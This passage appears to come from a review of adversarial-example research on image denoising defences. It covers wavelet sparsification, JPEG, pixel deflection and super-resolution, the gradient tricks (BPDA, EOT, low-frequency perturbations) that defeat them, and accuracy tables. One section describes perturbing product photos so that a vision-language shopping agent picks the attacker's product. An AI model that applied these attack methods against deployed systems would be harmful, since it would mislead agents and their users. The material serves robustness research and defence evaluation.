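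At this budget the support condition is of little use. The smallest of 27 kept coefficients is at most the Euclidean length of the image divided by √27. A digit with white strokes over a quarter of its 20-by-20 box has a length of 10, so λ is at most 1.9, and the condition requires ‖ψ_k‖₁ < 4.8 for every pattern. Only the two finest Haar levels satisfy this. In practice the support was much more stable than the condition suggests, so the defence may still weaken the attack as the theory describes, although this is not guaranteed.

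Gopalakrishnan and colleagues tried three ways of taking gradients through the front end. The simplest, BPDA with the identity, treats the front end as if it did nothing. The second projects the gradient onto the K patterns kept for the current image, which is the front end's true derivative wherever a tiny change to the image doesn't alter which patterns are kept. The third, iterated projection, runs 20 rounds of refinement inside each attack step. The table gives the defended network's accuracy, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

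| Attack | Identity | Projection | Iterated projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 85.35% | 88.18% | 85.84% |
| Locally linear, one step | 82.02% | 86.08% | 78.27% |
| Iterative FGSM | 74.97% | 79.88% | 75.33% |
| Locally linear, iterative | 76.00% | 77.27% | 74.38% |
| FGSM with momentum | 74.79% | 73.55% | not tested |
| PGD, 100 restarts | 64.62% | 65.48% | 61.04% |

Surprisingly, the true derivative made a weaker attack than the crude identity in five of the six rows. This is probably because the derivative is zero in every direction outside the patterns currently kept, so the attacker can't see from it that pushing a discarded coefficient might bring it into the support. Iterated projection, which keeps updating the support, was the strongest version of PGD and of both locally linear attacks, but the identity was slightly better for the two FGSM attacks.

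So a better estimate of the support can strengthen the attack, by 4.4 points for PGD. The published 61.04% is the accuracy under the treatment that did the most damage overall. An attacker could run all three treatments on each image and keep whichever succeeded, which would make accuracy the same or lower.

More steps made little difference. With the identity and a step size of 0.01, iterative FGSM left accuracy at 80.84% after 20 steps, 75.13% after 100 and 74.97% after 1,000. Random restarts mattered much more, with PGD under the same gradient treatment reducing accuracy to 64.62%. A single long run had therefore levelled off without finding the best attack, and there is no particular reason to think 100 restarts are enough. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues suggest that a random start helps by flipping many switches at once, taking the network outside the range where their linear model is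 accurate.

They also tried the Carlini–Wagner attack, which minimises the Euclidean length of the perturbation without limiting the change to any one pixel. It reduced accuracy to 0.92%, although 94.18% of the perturbed images had at least one pixel changed by more than the budget of 0.2.

### Larger budgets and adversarial training

In his thesis, Gopalakrishnan tests the same digit network at three perturbation budgets, with and without adversarial training. This defence, the front end's main competitor, trains the network on images perturbed by PGD.

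| Budget | Sparsifying front end | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 92.18% | 95.83% |
| 0.2 | 61.04% | 92.95% |
| 0.3 | 13.15% | 90.57% |

The front end is competitive only at the smallest budget, ε = 0.1, and even there it does worse than a network that Eric Wong, Zico Kolter and colleagues trained for provable robustness. That network is guaranteed to classify at least 96.33% of the digits correctly under any attack within that budget. Gopalakrishnan attributes the front end's collapse at ε = 0.3 to sparse projections not being "nonlinear enough" to distinguish the image from a large perturbation. The front end's main practical advantage is faster training, since each training step with 40-step PGD takes roughly 40 times as long.

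Combining the front end with adversarial training gave mixed results. At ε = 0.2, adding adversarial training raised the front end's accuracy from 61.04% to 80.07%, still 13 points below adversarial training alone. The combination outperformed adversarial training alone when the attack was stronger than the one used in training. A network adversarially trained at ε = 0.1 and attacked at ε = 0.2 scored 35.65% without the front end and 69.04% with it.

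### Why digits are an easy case

These experiments show that the front end can help against an attacker who knows about it, at least when the image is very sparse and the attack is one of those in the table. They are a fair test of the mechanism because digits match the theory's assumptions more closely than photographs do.

The same features make results on digits a poor guide to results on photographs. Rounding every pixel to 0 or 1, without any transform, would erase any perturbation smaller than 0.5 from pixels that were originally pure black or pure white. Success on MNIST therefore does not show that wavelets are needed.

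Image size also matters, because in the Gaussian model the adaptive attack's effect relative to the typical score is proportional to ε√K when the kept patterns cover the image evenly. At K/N = 2%, a 28-by-28 digit has 15 kept coefficients and a 256-by-256 photograph has 1,311. With the same ε and contrast, the attack is about nine times as strong on the photograph. A digit's kept wavelets also cluster around its strokes, which reduces the attacker's share below √(K/N). However, the usual budgets for photographs are much smaller than 0.2, which weakens the attack on them.

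### CIFAR-10

The early version of Gopalakrishnan and colleagues' paper reports only digit experiments, but Gopalakrishnan's thesis adds an experiment on CIFAR-10. It uses a 32-layer residual network, a longer wavelet called Symlet-9 and a perturbation budget of 2/255, a quarter of the usual 8/255. The attack is PGD with 1,000 steps. The front end separates brightness from colour and keeps 3.5% of the brightness coefficients but only 1% in each of the two colour channels, because people are less sensitive to detail in colour. This leaves roughly 56 of 3,072 coefficients.

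| Defence | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.11% | 11.32% |
| Front end | 62.30% | 39.60% |
| Adversarial training | 88.63% | 66.82% |
| Both, with a milder front end | 88.02% | 67.21% |

The front end more than triples robust accuracy but greatly reduces accuracy on unattacked images. The defended network misclassifies 38% of the images before any attack, about the error one would expect after discarding 98% of an already small image. The attack still changes the label of more than a third of the images that the network classifies correctly. Adversarial training does better on both measures.

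The last row is the most favourable to sparsity, and the thesis describes it as encouraging. The combined defence beats adversarial training alone by 0.39 points, or 39 of the 10,000 test images, and a different random start to training could produce a difference that small. Its front end also keeps 50% of the brightness coefficients and 25% of the colour ones. By the thesis's argument about linear classifiers, a front end that keeps so many gives little protection, so nearly all of the robustness probably comes from adversarial training.

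The designers of the defence also designed the attacks in all of these experiments. Gopalakrishnan concludes that sparse projections alone are not enough against large perturbations, and proposes learning the patterns from data and choosing coefficients more cleverly than by size. Members of the same group later learned the patterns from data in *Sparse Coding Frontend for Robust Neural Networks* (2021). Their front end also rounds each coefficient it keeps to +1 or −1, so that a perturbation added to those coefficients can no longer pass through.

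## Wavelet and JPEG denoising of photographs, and gradients taken through it

Wavelet and JPEG denoisers let a classifier recover the right label for many adversarial photographs if the attacker doesn't account for them. Attackers who compute gradients through the denoiser have usually reduced accuracy to between 0% and 2%. Rounding and randomness make those gradients somewhat harder to compute, but wavelet thresholding hardly does because it can be differentiated in the ordinary way.

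### Pixel deflection and its parts

Pixel deflection, the defence by Prakash and colleagues, has two stages. The first replaces a random pixel with another from the square window around it, and does this 100 times. It favours background pixels, using a heat map of where the classifier finds evidence of an object. The map averages over the classifier's five highest-ranked labels because the top label is probably wrong on an attacked image. The second stage separates brightness from colour, applies a Haar transform, soft-thresholds the coefficients with BayesShrink and inverts the transform. The system repeats both stages ten times and takes a majority vote.

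The table gives accuracy for ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet classifier, on photographs it labelled correctly before the attack. None of the attackers knew about the defence. Iterative FGSM is PGD without the random start. DeepFool, L-BFGS and Carlini–Wagner search for a perturbation of small Euclidean length, and the saliency-map attack changes the most influential pixels.

| Attack | No defence | Wavelets | JPEG | Pixel swaps | Swaps and wavelets |
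|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 98.7% | 96.1% | 97.4% | 98.9% |
| FGSM | 20.0% | 40.6% | 49.1% | 79.7% | 81.5% |
| Iterative FGSM | 14.1% | 31.2% | 49.1% | 82.4% | 83.7% |
| DeepFool | 26.3% | 61.1% | 67.8% | 86.3% | 90.3% |
| L-BFGS | 12.1% | 67.2% | 71.8% | 90.3% | 91.6% |
| Saliency map | 25.5% | 89.1% | 91.6% | 95.7% | 97.0% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 4.8% | 95.4% | 85.5% | 95.4% | 98.0% |

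Most of the improvement comes from the pixel swaps. Adding wavelets to them gains another 1.3 to 4.0 points under attack. On their own, wavelets beat JPEG only against the Carlini–Wagner attack.

BayesShrink removes little noise at the setting used here, which may explain the weak results for wavelets alone. The researchers set the noise level σ to 0.04 on the 0-to-1 scale, or about 10 grey levels. The threshold is σ²/σ_x, where σ_x is the typical size of the clean coefficients. For a photograph with a 1/f² spectrum and a pixel standard deviation of 50, the threshold is about 5 grey levels at level 1 and 1.3 at level 3. Noise with σ = 10 moves every coefficient by about 10, so these thresholds remove only a small part of it.

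Stronger thresholds lowered accuracy, though. Replacing BayesShrink with the universal threshold, which would be nearly 50 grey levels for the same σ, reduced accuracy against FGSM to 63.8%, well below the 79.7% for swaps without wavelets. SureShrink also gave 79.7%.

They also tried hard thresholding, and accuracy on unattacked photographs fell to 39.5%. They attribute this to hard thresholding tending to over-blur. That explanation can't be right if the thresholds were equal, since both rules delete the same coefficients and the hard rule leaves the others unchanged. The threshold in this test must have been much higher, so the result is weak evidence about the rule itself.

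### JPEG, total variation and super-resolution

Guo and colleagues tested five transformations: cropping and rescaling, storing each pixel with fewer bits, JPEG compression, total variation minimisation and image quilting. Total variation minimisation drops random pixels, then looks for an image that agrees with the remaining ones and has a small sum of absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. It is related to wavelet shrinkage because it favours images in which most of these differences are zero. Quilting rebuilds the picture from small patches of clean photographs. Athalye and colleagues, who reproduced the results, report that the best of the five kept accuracy above 60% against attackers unaware of the defence.

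Shaham and colleagues compared denoisers on 1,000 photographs from a 2017 competition. On unattacked photographs, soft thresholding lowered accuracy the least, from 95.6% to 91.1%. Accuracy was 90.1% with a half-resolution wavelet approximation, 88.3% with JPEG, and 79.6% with principal component analysis, which keeps the few patterns that explain most of the variation within an image.

The ranking changed under attack. JPEG mostly matched or beat the other methods against attackers unaware of the defence, although soft thresholding overtook it when FGSM perturbations became large. But JPEG at this setting lowered accuracy on clean images by 7.3 points, compared with 4.5 for soft thresholding. The researchers tuned each method for accuracy under attack, not for an equal loss on clean images, so JPEG's lead may only reflect heavier denoising.

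Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Image Super-Resolution as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, applied BayesShrink wavelet denoising, again with σ = 0.04, and then a neural network that doubled the width and height of the picture and filled in plausible fine detail. The classifier, Inception-v3, received the enlarged picture. They compared this with the earlier defences on the same 5,000 photographs, all of which Inception-v3 labelled correctly before the attack. The last column shows results for an attack that randomly resizes and pads the image while it computes the perturbation, and smooths its steps with momentum.

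| Defence | No attack | FGSM, 10/255 | Iterative FGSM | Carlini–Wagner | Random resizing with momentum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 30.5% | 11.4% | 0.8% | 0.6% |
| JPEG | 96.0% | 48.8% | 77.5% | 80.5% | 1.3% |
| Quilting and total variation | 96.2% | 54.6% | 85.7% | 85.3% | 1.7% |
| Pixel deflection | 91.9% | 58.9% | 90.9% | 90.4% | 21.9% |
| Wavelets only | 94.0% | 32.7% | 76.4% | 76.3% | 5.8% |
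| Super-resolution only | 96.2% | 73.3% | 95.9% | 95.6% | 27.1% |
| Wavelets and super-resolution | 97.0% | 79.7% | 96.2% | 96.0% | 31.7% |

As with pixel deflection, the wavelets are the junior partner. They add 6.4 points against FGSM and almost nothing against the plain iterative attack.

### Recovering the label without removing the perturbation

Some of the results show that these tables do not measure how much of the perturbation each method removes.

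The pixel swaps change at most 100 pixels, about 0.1% of the photograph, and leave the rest of the perturbation in place, yet accuracy against iterative FGSM rises from 14.1% to 82.4%. Even more surprisingly, Mustafa and colleagues report a similar gain from a baseline that deletes nothing. They enlarged the attacked photographs by repeating each pixel, and accuracy against iterative FGSM rose from 10.1% to 86.4%.

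The likely explanation is that these attacks fit the perturbation very closely to one input. Almost any change to that input spoils the fit and restores the original label, which often still has the second-highest score. Prakash and colleagues found that the wrong label had ranked second for the clean image in 38% of cases.

If so, results against unaware attackers should depend heavily on how the attack was run, and they do. Both papers used BayesShrink with the same σ against attacks on a ResNet-50. Against iterative FGSM, wavelets alone gave 31.2% in one paper and 71.2% in the other. The attack settings differ, and the 40-point gap is larger than most differences between defences.

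An attacker can also make the perturbation less finely tuned without knowing anything about the defence. The attack in the last column of the table above optimises its perturbation to survive random resizing. This reduced accuracy from 77.5% to 1.3% with JPEG denoising, and from 76.4% to 5.8% with wavelet denoising.

### The derivative of a wavelet threshold

An adaptive attacker needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the original pixels, taken through both the denoiser and the classifier. For wavelet thresholding, computing this gradient requires one extra transform.

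Let Ψ be the matrix whose columns are the wavelet patterns, so that Ψᵀx lists the coefficients of an image x and multiplying a list of coefficients by Ψ rebuilds the image. Soft thresholding at a fixed threshold t is

g(x) = Ψ·S_t(Ψᵀx),

where S_t applies the soft rule to each coefficient. As a function of one coefficient, S_t has slope 1 above t and below −t, and slope 0 in between. The derivative of the whole denoiser is therefore

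ΨDΨᵀ,

where D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each coefficient that survives and a 0 for each one that does not. By the chain rule, the gradient the attacker wants is

ΨDΨᵀ∇L(g(x)),

where ∇L(g(x)) is the classifier's own gradient at the denoised image. In practice the attacker takes that gradient, computes its wavelet coefficients, zeroes the ones that the denoiser zeroed and transforms back. This is the projection P_K from the linear theory, with the surviving coefficients as the support.

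Hard thresholding has the same derivative, except that its output jumps when a coefficient crosses the threshold. BayesShrink is slightly more complicated because the threshold depends on the image. In a subband of n coefficients, increasing coefficient y_i changes the threshold at the rate

−t·y_i/(nσ_x²).

That is one more smooth term, and the software that computes gradients for neural networks includes it automatically.

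Athalye and colleagues state that if a denoiser is smooth and differentiable, ordinary gradients through the denoiser and classifier together are often enough to defeat the defence. For example, a defence by Fangzhou Liao and colleagues denoises images with a trained neural network, which is differentiable. Athalye and Carlini ran unmodified PGD through the whole system with a perturbation budget of 4/255. The attack reduced accuracy to 0% and produced their chosen wrong label on every image.

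As the digit experiments suggested, the exact derivative does have a blind spot: it ignores deleted coefficients that a larger push would bring back.

### Rounding, pixel swaps and BPDA

JPEG is a harder case because of its rounding step. Suppose the step size for some coefficient is 40 and the coefficient is 57. JPEG stores 57/40 ≈ 1.4 as 1, and the decoder returns 40. If the attacker raises the coefficient to 59, the output is still 40, but at 61 it jumps to 80. The output's slope is zero everywhere except at the jumps, where it does not exist, so the exact gradient is useless to the attacker.

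BPDA with the identity avoids the problem by replacing the gradient of f(g(x)) at x with the gradient of the classifier f at the denoised image g(x). In code, the attacker denoises the current image, computes the classifier's gradient there, and applies the step to the undenoised image.

Athalye and colleagues justify using the identity as a substitute by noting that such a denoiser satisfies g(x) ≈ x. A defender can hardly avoid this, because the classifier learned from ordinary photographs and a denoiser that changed them a lot would lower accuracy even without an attack.

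Two functions can be close in value without being close in slope. The staircase is always within half a step of its input, but its slope is zero between jumps. The attacker can use the average slope over a distance comparable to the perturbation. If a coefficient is equally likely to lie anywhere between two jumps, raising it by d crosses a jump with probability d/40, and crossing one moves the output by 40. The average change is therefore d, the same as for the identity.

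The assumption fails for the many high-frequency coefficients that lie close to zero. Small changes to these don't cross a rounding or thresholding boundary, so BPDA uses some of the perturbation budget on changes that have no effect. Its approximate gradient is right often enough for the attack to work, but because of the errors the attack tends to need more steps than one with exact gradients.

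The forward pass has to use the real denoiser. When Athalye and colleagues used the smooth substitute for both the forward and backward passes against two other defences, the attack was much weaker against one and completely ineffective against the other. They also note that BPDA can help when an exact derivative exists but is uninformative, as with deleted wavelet coefficients.

Pixel swaps are easier to take gradients through than Prakash and colleagues suggest when they call their defence non-differentiable. The choice of which pixels to swap has no derivative, but once it is made, copying one pixel over another is a linear operation. The matrix for this operation differs from the identity in at most 100 pixels, so replacing it with the identity when computing gradients loses very little.

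### Averaging over random draws

Random defences create another difficulty, because the gradient for one random draw may not suit the next. Expectation over transformation (EOT) deals with this by attacking the average. If T is the random transformation, the attacker maximises the expected loss E[L(T(x))], and since the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients,

∇E[L(T(x))] = E[∇L(T(x))].

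At each step the attacker draws several random versions of the defence, computes a gradient through each and follows the mean. The random error in the mean shrinks as one over the square root of the number of draws. Athalye and colleagues found that ten draws per step were enough against one defence that drops random units inside the network.

Having many possible random transformations offers little protection, as a defence by Cihang Xie and colleagues shows. It resizes each image to a random width between 299 and 330 pixels and pads it to 331 at a random position, which allows 12,528 combinations. Its designers considered an attack over many of these computationally impossible and instead tested one on a small fixed set, which left accuracy at 32.8%. EOT draws fresh samples at every step, so it doesn't need to try every combination. It reduced accuracy to 0% with a budget of 0.031, or about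 8/255.

One reason to expect this is that a random defence, to be useful, must give a clean photograph the same label on nearly every draw. The classifier's behaviour therefore cannot vary much between draws, so a direction that raises the average loss will usually raise the loss on most draws. The majority vote in pixel deflection makes the system's answer even more consistent, which helps accuracy on clean images but also gives the attacker a steadier target.

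When a defence is both random and non-differentiable, the attacker can combine the two methods by averaging BPDA gradients over several draws.

### Accuracy when the attack includes the denoiser

Athalye and Carlini attacked pixel deflection with projected gradient descent (PGD), using backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) for the pixel swaps. In their strictest test, they chose a specific wrong label and counted the attack on an image as successful only if the defended system gave that label in nine runs out of ten. The attack succeeded on 97% of images.

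Athalye and colleagues attacked Guo and colleagues' transformations using EOT for cropping, BPDA for JPEG and reduced bit depth, and both for total variation minimisation and quilting. They limited the perturbation's Euclidean norm to about 1% of the image's. For an image with a root-mean-square pixel value of 128, this allows a root-mean-square change of about 1.3 grey levels.

Zhang and Gao (2021), in *Countering Adversarial Examples*, ran 1,000 steps of BPDA against JPEG, total variation minimisation and feature distillation. Feature distillation is a variant of JPEG whose rounding steps are meant to remove perturbations while keeping what a network needs. They did this to show that their own defence was better, and they give no perturbation budget for the test.

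| Defence | Accuracy, attacker unaware | Accuracy, attack through the denoiser | Budget in the second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel deflection | 81.5–98.0% | 0% | 4/255 |
| Best of Guo and colleagues' transformations | over 60% | 0% | 1% of image length (l2) |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 50.0% | 1% | not given |
| Feature distillation | 53.3% | 2% | not given |
| Total variation minimisation | 48.8% | 0% | not given |

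The two accuracy columns come from different attacks, and in the last three rows also from different classifiers, so the exact drops mean little. In those rows, the first column is accuracy under iterative FGSM at 4/255, for a classifier that scored only 65.4% with no attack or defence. Accuracy in the second column is so close to zero that these differences don't change the conclusion.

Shaham and colleagues, by contrast, found that JPEG still did well against attackers who knew about it. They used BPDA and a second method that denoises the gradient, but only within FGSM, which takes a single step. BPDA relies on gradient errors averaging out over many steps, so a one-step version is a poor test of it, and Zhang and Gao's 1% for JPEG is the better guide.

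### The defenders' replies

Mustafa and colleagues wrote after BPDA had appeared and tested their defence against it. They argue that the defence does not work by hiding gradients, because attackers who knew about it did more damage than attackers who did not:

| Attack | Attacker unaware | Attacker informed |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, 2/255 | 87.5% | 60.7% |
| FGSM, 5/255 | 79.9% | 49.5% |
| FGSM, 10/255 | 70.1% | 36.0% |
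| Iterative FGSM, 16/255 | 90.1% | 30.7% |

Accuracy was 90.9% without an attack, and even in these figures an informed attacker who takes one step of 5/255 lowers it by 41 points.

Their test of BPDA and EOT is hard to reconcile with this. Mustafa and colleagues report that PGD combined with EOT, at a budget of 8/255, lowered accuracy by only 8.9%. That is about a fifth of the damage done by a single step with a smaller budget. Athalye and colleagues list this pattern as a warning sign, since a working iterative attack should do at least as well as one step. EOT was also an odd choice, because neither wavelet shrinkage nor the enlarging network contains any randomness to average over. The small drop in accuracy is therefore probably due to a failed attack and isn't good evidence that the defence works.

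A better attack could run PGD through the whole system, much as one did through Liao and colleagues' denoiser, because the first part is a soft threshold and the second is a neural network, and both have usable derivatives. The 30.7% accuracy against iterative FGSM is probably the most informative number in the paper, but it is only an upper limit on robust accuracy.

Zhang and Gao instead use an ensemble of five networks. They compress the image at different levels, send each version to its own network and average the networks' confidences. They trained the networks on compressed images with added Gaussian noise. Under the BPDA attack that reduced JPEG's accuracy to 1%, the ensemble's accuracy was 60%, compared with 78% without an attack. They argue that BPDA needs one smooth function that approximates five different transformations at once, which they consider extremely difficult to find.

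The argument does not account for how BPDA works on denoisers. All five transformations return something close to their input, so the identity approximates every one of them. The attacker also does not need a single function to approximate the whole ensemble, because the ensemble's loss is computed from five outputs and its gradient is a weighted sum of five gradients, each of which BPDA can estimate separately. This takes five passes per step instead of one. Athalye and colleagues observe that ensembles of defences are usually not much stronger than their strongest member.

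Some of the 60% may still be real. Zhang and Gao report that a network trained with their noise method was about 40% accurate under PGD at 2/255 and 28% at 4/255, close to two fast versions of adversarial training. If those results are correct, the robustness comes from training, and the transformations may contribute little to it.

Their choice of rounding step also protects less than they intend. They reason that an l-infinity perturbation of ε can move a coefficient of an 8-by-8 block by at most 8ε, so they set the step to 16ε for the frequencies that matter most visually. But a change of less than half a step is certain to round away only if the coefficient started exactly on a multiple of the step. If it started a distance r from the nearest multiple, the attacker needs to move it only 8ε − r to make it round to a different one. An attacker can do this to most such coefficients, and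 each time the output changes by 16ε.

A third idea, from Zheng (2020) in *Investigating Image Applications Based on Spatial-Frequency Transform and Deep Learning Techniques*, is to extend the classifier's input with data from a wavelet transform and add wavelet denoising, so that an adversarial example has to fool the network through both parts of the input. This constrains the attacker, but it doesn't obstruct the gradient, because a wavelet transform is linear and the attacker can differentiate through it exactly.

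### Hiding the choice of denoiser

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, by Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), tests whether an attacker who expects a denoiser but doesn't know which one will fail, as some defenders may hope. They attacked a ResNet-50 behind one denoiser with a budget of 4/255, then tried the same perturbed photographs on the same classifier behind other denoisers.

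Only 19.4% of attacks on the bare classifier survived JPEG at a quality setting of 20. When the perturbation was instead optimised through a small diffusion model, a generative network that removes noise in steps, 82.2% survived, even though JPEG was never used in computing it. Two simple blurring filters in the same test were less effective than JPEG, with attacks succeeding 94.2% and 96.2% of the time. The experiment did not include a wavelet denoiser, but wavelet shrinkage is a mild filter of the same general kind, and there is no obvious reason for it to do much better.

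The choice of stand-in affects how often the attack succeeds. Perturbations computed through a blurring filter succeeded against JPEG only 36% to 39% of the time. Wang and colleagues suggest that a weak denoiser leaves too many places where a perturbation can survive, and that the attack comes to rely on places that another denoiser will clean.

They also compared how denoisers change clean photographs, to explain why BPDA suits some better than others. Blurring filters and JPEG returned images close to the input, while diffusion models made larger, structured changes. The identity is therefore a reasonable substitute for blurring filters and JPEG but a bad one for diffusion models. This fits the older results, in which BPDA with the identity was enough to defeat JPEG.

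### JPEG in front of a shopping agent

The same weakness appears in newer systems. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studied an AI agent that reads a rendered shop page with five product cards and picks the product a user asked for. The agent runs on Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model that accepts images and text. The attacker alters the photo on one wrong card so that the agent will choose it. The perturbation budget is 64/255, eight times the usual one. The changes are plainly visible, but people could still recognise the products.

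JPEG compression at quality 60 lowered the agent's accuracy on clean pages by 3 points. When attackers did not know about the compression, the agent chose correctly on 40.0% of 60 attacked pages. When the attacker optimised through JPEG with BPDA, this fell to 8.3% (95% interval 1.7% to 16.7%). Picking a card at random would give 20%. With Gaussian noise instead of JPEG, accuracy fell from 39.6% to 12.1% when the attacker optimised through the noise, averaging over two draws per step. With a diffusion purifier, accuracy fell by 30 points in the same test, to 57.5%.

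Heavier compression helped against unaware attackers. At quality 10 the agent chose correctly on 68.3% of the attacked pages, though its accuracy on clean pages fell by 7.5 points. But such gains depend on what the attacker prepared for. In a second task, answering questions about text in photographs, the perturbation budget was 8/255 and the attackers optimised their perturbations to survive a range of JPEG qualities without knowing which one the defender used. Accuracy with JPEG at quality 20 was 66.9% when that range was 60 to 95, and fell to 57.1% once the researchers added a perturbation optimised for qualities from 10 to 95.

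Lin and colleagues also tested how well rounding explains the protection that JPEG does give. For each coefficient, they checked whether the perturbation was too small to change the rounded value, in which case JPEG produces the same value as it would for the clean image. The share of such coefficients predicted accuracy only weakly, with rank correlations of 0.19 on the text task and 0.26 on the shop pages. As with pixel swaps, removing the perturbation seems to account for only part of the benefit.

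JPEG sometimes hinders even an informed attacker. Lin and colleagues cite an earlier attack on the same family of models. It succeeded 93.3% of the time with no defence and 21.6% of the time against JPEG at quality 75. Optimising through JPEG raised the success rate to only 53.3%. Some of the remaining 40-point gap may be protection that an attacker cannot overcome with a fixed budget, and some may close with more steps or a better substitute for JPEG's rounding.

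## Perturbations placed in the coefficients the denoiser keeps

An attacker can also defeat a denoiser by building the perturbation only from patterns the denoiser keeps. This takes less knowledge than computing gradients through the denoiser, because almost every denoiser keeps low frequencies, which are the gradual changes in brightness and colour across an image. Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, raised an attack's success rate against one denoiser from 5.8% to 60% by confining the perturbation to low frequencies. But low-frequency perturbations are easier to see than others with the same size limit, and they are usually slightly less effective against undefended networks.

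### The filtered gradient attack

Shaham and colleagues derived the attack for any orthonormal basis. They put the patterns that the denoiser keeps into the columns of a matrix D_r and the patterns that it removes into the columns of D_f. The image is then

x = D_r z_r + D_f z_f,

where z_r and z_f list the coefficients. The attacker changes only z_r. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, the chain rule gives D_rᵀg as the gradient with respect to z_r. Multiplying by D_r turns this list of coefficients back into an image:

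D_r D_rᵀ g.

The matrix D_r D_rᵀ is the projection P_K from the linear theory, applied here to g instead of a linear classifier's weights. Among small perturbations of a given Euclidean length made from the retained patterns, the one in the direction D_r D_rᵀ g raises the loss most.

The exact gradient through a thresholding denoiser contains the same projection, but the attacker computes g at the denoised image, whereas Shaham and colleagues compute it at the original. BPDA with the identity also computes g at the denoised image but omits the projection.

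For an l-infinity budget, Shaham and colleagues modify FGSM by passing the gradient through the denoiser before taking the sign. This suits a low-pass filter, which keeps the same frequencies in every image. Soft thresholding and JPEG select coefficients by size, so when applied to a gradient they keep the coefficients that are large in the gradient, which need not be the ones that are large in the image. A better attack would record which coefficients survive when the image is denoised, and keep only those in the gradient. The mismatch between the gradient's coefficients and the image's may have helped JPEG perform best in their test.

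*WaveTransform* (Anshumaan et al., 2020) splits the image into wavelet subbands and adds noise directly to the coefficients in chosen subbands, which can include the coarse averages. It adjusts the noise over many steps to increase the loss.

### What the sign step puts back

The filtered gradient consists entirely of retained patterns, but its sign may not. Taking the sign pixel by pixel turns a smooth wave into a square one, and a square wave contains higher frequencies:

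sign(cos θ) = (4/π)(cos θ − ⅓ cos 3θ + ⅕ cos 5θ − …).

The original frequency holds 8/π², or 81%, of the square wave's energy. Another 9% is at three times that frequency, and the remaining 10% is at even higher frequencies. A low-pass filter that keeps only the original frequency therefore removes 19% of the perturbation's energy.

With Haar wavelets, by contrast, taking the sign moves no energy into deleted coefficients if the denoiser keeps every coefficient coarser than some level, because the filtered gradient and its sign are then constant on each block. However, thresholding usually leaves gaps in the set of retained patterns. For example, a denoiser might keep only the overall brightness of a row of four pixels and the contrast between the first two. If the filtered gradient is (3, −1, 1, 1), its sign is (1, −1, 1, 1), which has a left–right coefficient of −1. A quarter of the sign's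 energy is therefore in a pattern that the denoiser deletes.

In *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) point out the same effect in their version of PGD, which filters the gradient with a DCT. Their l2 perturbations stay strictly within the chosen frequencies, because an l2 step only rescales the filtered gradient.

The leak does the attacker little harm. If u is the filtered gradient, at least ‖u‖₁²/(N‖u‖₂²) of the energy of sign(u) stays in the retained patterns, which is 64% if the entries of u follow a Gaussian distribution. For a linear classifier behind a fixed projection, ε·sign(u) is still the best perturbation within the budget, however much of it the denoiser removes. Filtering again after the sign step would remove the leaked part but exceed the budget. For example, filtering a square wave of height ε leaves a cosine that peaks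 at 1.27ε, which the attacker would have to shrink by a fifth. The leak matters more to researchers who want to know which frequencies a network is sensitive to, because an attack nominally confined to one frequency also tests others.

### Four defences from the 2017 competition

Earlier researchers had found low-frequency attacks effective, but it was unclear whether the low frequencies themselves mattered or whether any smaller search space would work. Sharma and colleagues used four masks to distinguish between these explanations. For each mask, they applied a DCT to the whole 299-by-299 perturbation, set some coefficients to zero and transformed back. The attack optimised the loss computed with the masked perturbation.

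The low mask keeps the lowest n by n frequencies, which is 18.3% of all frequencies when n = 128. The high mask keeps the same number of the highest frequencies, which form a border about 29 frequencies wide when n = 128. The middle mask removes equal numbers from both ends of the spectrum, and the random mask keeps randomly chosen rows and columns. The experiments also used n = 256, 64 and 32.

The experiments used 1,000 images from the 2017 NeurIPS competition on adversarial attacks and defences, along with the winning attack, an iterative FGSM with momentum. Perturbations were limited to 16/255 when any wrong label counted as success and 32/255 when the attacker had to produce a specific label.

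The four best defences in the competition each put a preprocessor in front of a group of networks, and all four groups included the same adversarially trained network. The winner used the trained denoiser by Fangzhou Liao and colleagues, and the second used Cihang Xie and colleagues' random resizing and padding. The third sheared, shifted, zoomed and rotated the image, and the fourth replaced each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood. Sharma and colleagues put each preprocessor in front of the shared adversarially trained network alone.

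In the first test, the attacker knew the network but not the preprocessor. Averaged over the four defences, low-frequency perturbations succeeded far more often than unconstrained ones. They succeeded as often against Liao and colleagues' denoiser as with no denoiser. The other three masks always did worse than the low-frequency mask, so a smaller search space does not explain the result. Blurring the perturbation, or shrinking and then enlarging it, worked about as well as the low-frequency mask.

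In a second test, the attacker didn't know the network either, and computed the perturbations on other networks. The table shows success rates after ten steps, with n = 128, for perturbations from three normally trained networks and from three adversarially trained ones.

| Target | Normal sources, unconstrained | Normal sources, low-frequency | Adversarially trained sources, unconstrained | Adversarially trained sources, low-frequency |
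|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normally trained network | 70% | 65% | 19% | 62% |
| Adversarially trained network | 18% | 46% | 13% | 60% |
| … with trained denoiser | 21% | 48% | 5.8% | 60% |
| … with resizing and padding | 20% | 43% | 13% | 55% |
| … with shears and rotations | 20% | 46% | 16% | 54% |
| … with median smoothing | 24% | 43% | 18% | 59% |

Low-frequency perturbations from adversarially trained networks succeeded almost as often against the defended networks as against the undefended one. But the table is better evidence about adversarial training than about denoisers. Only the trained denoiser clearly reduced the success of unconstrained perturbations, from 13% to 5.8%, and the other preprocessors gave little protection even against those. The first test is better evidence about denoisers because it compares the same network with and without them. None of the four defences used wavelets,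 but wavelet shrinkage also leaves most coarse patterns in place, so it should have the same weakness.

### Attacks that only query the model

Some attackers can't compute gradients and can only submit images and read the model's answers. Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018) showed in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* that low-frequency perturbations help these attackers too.

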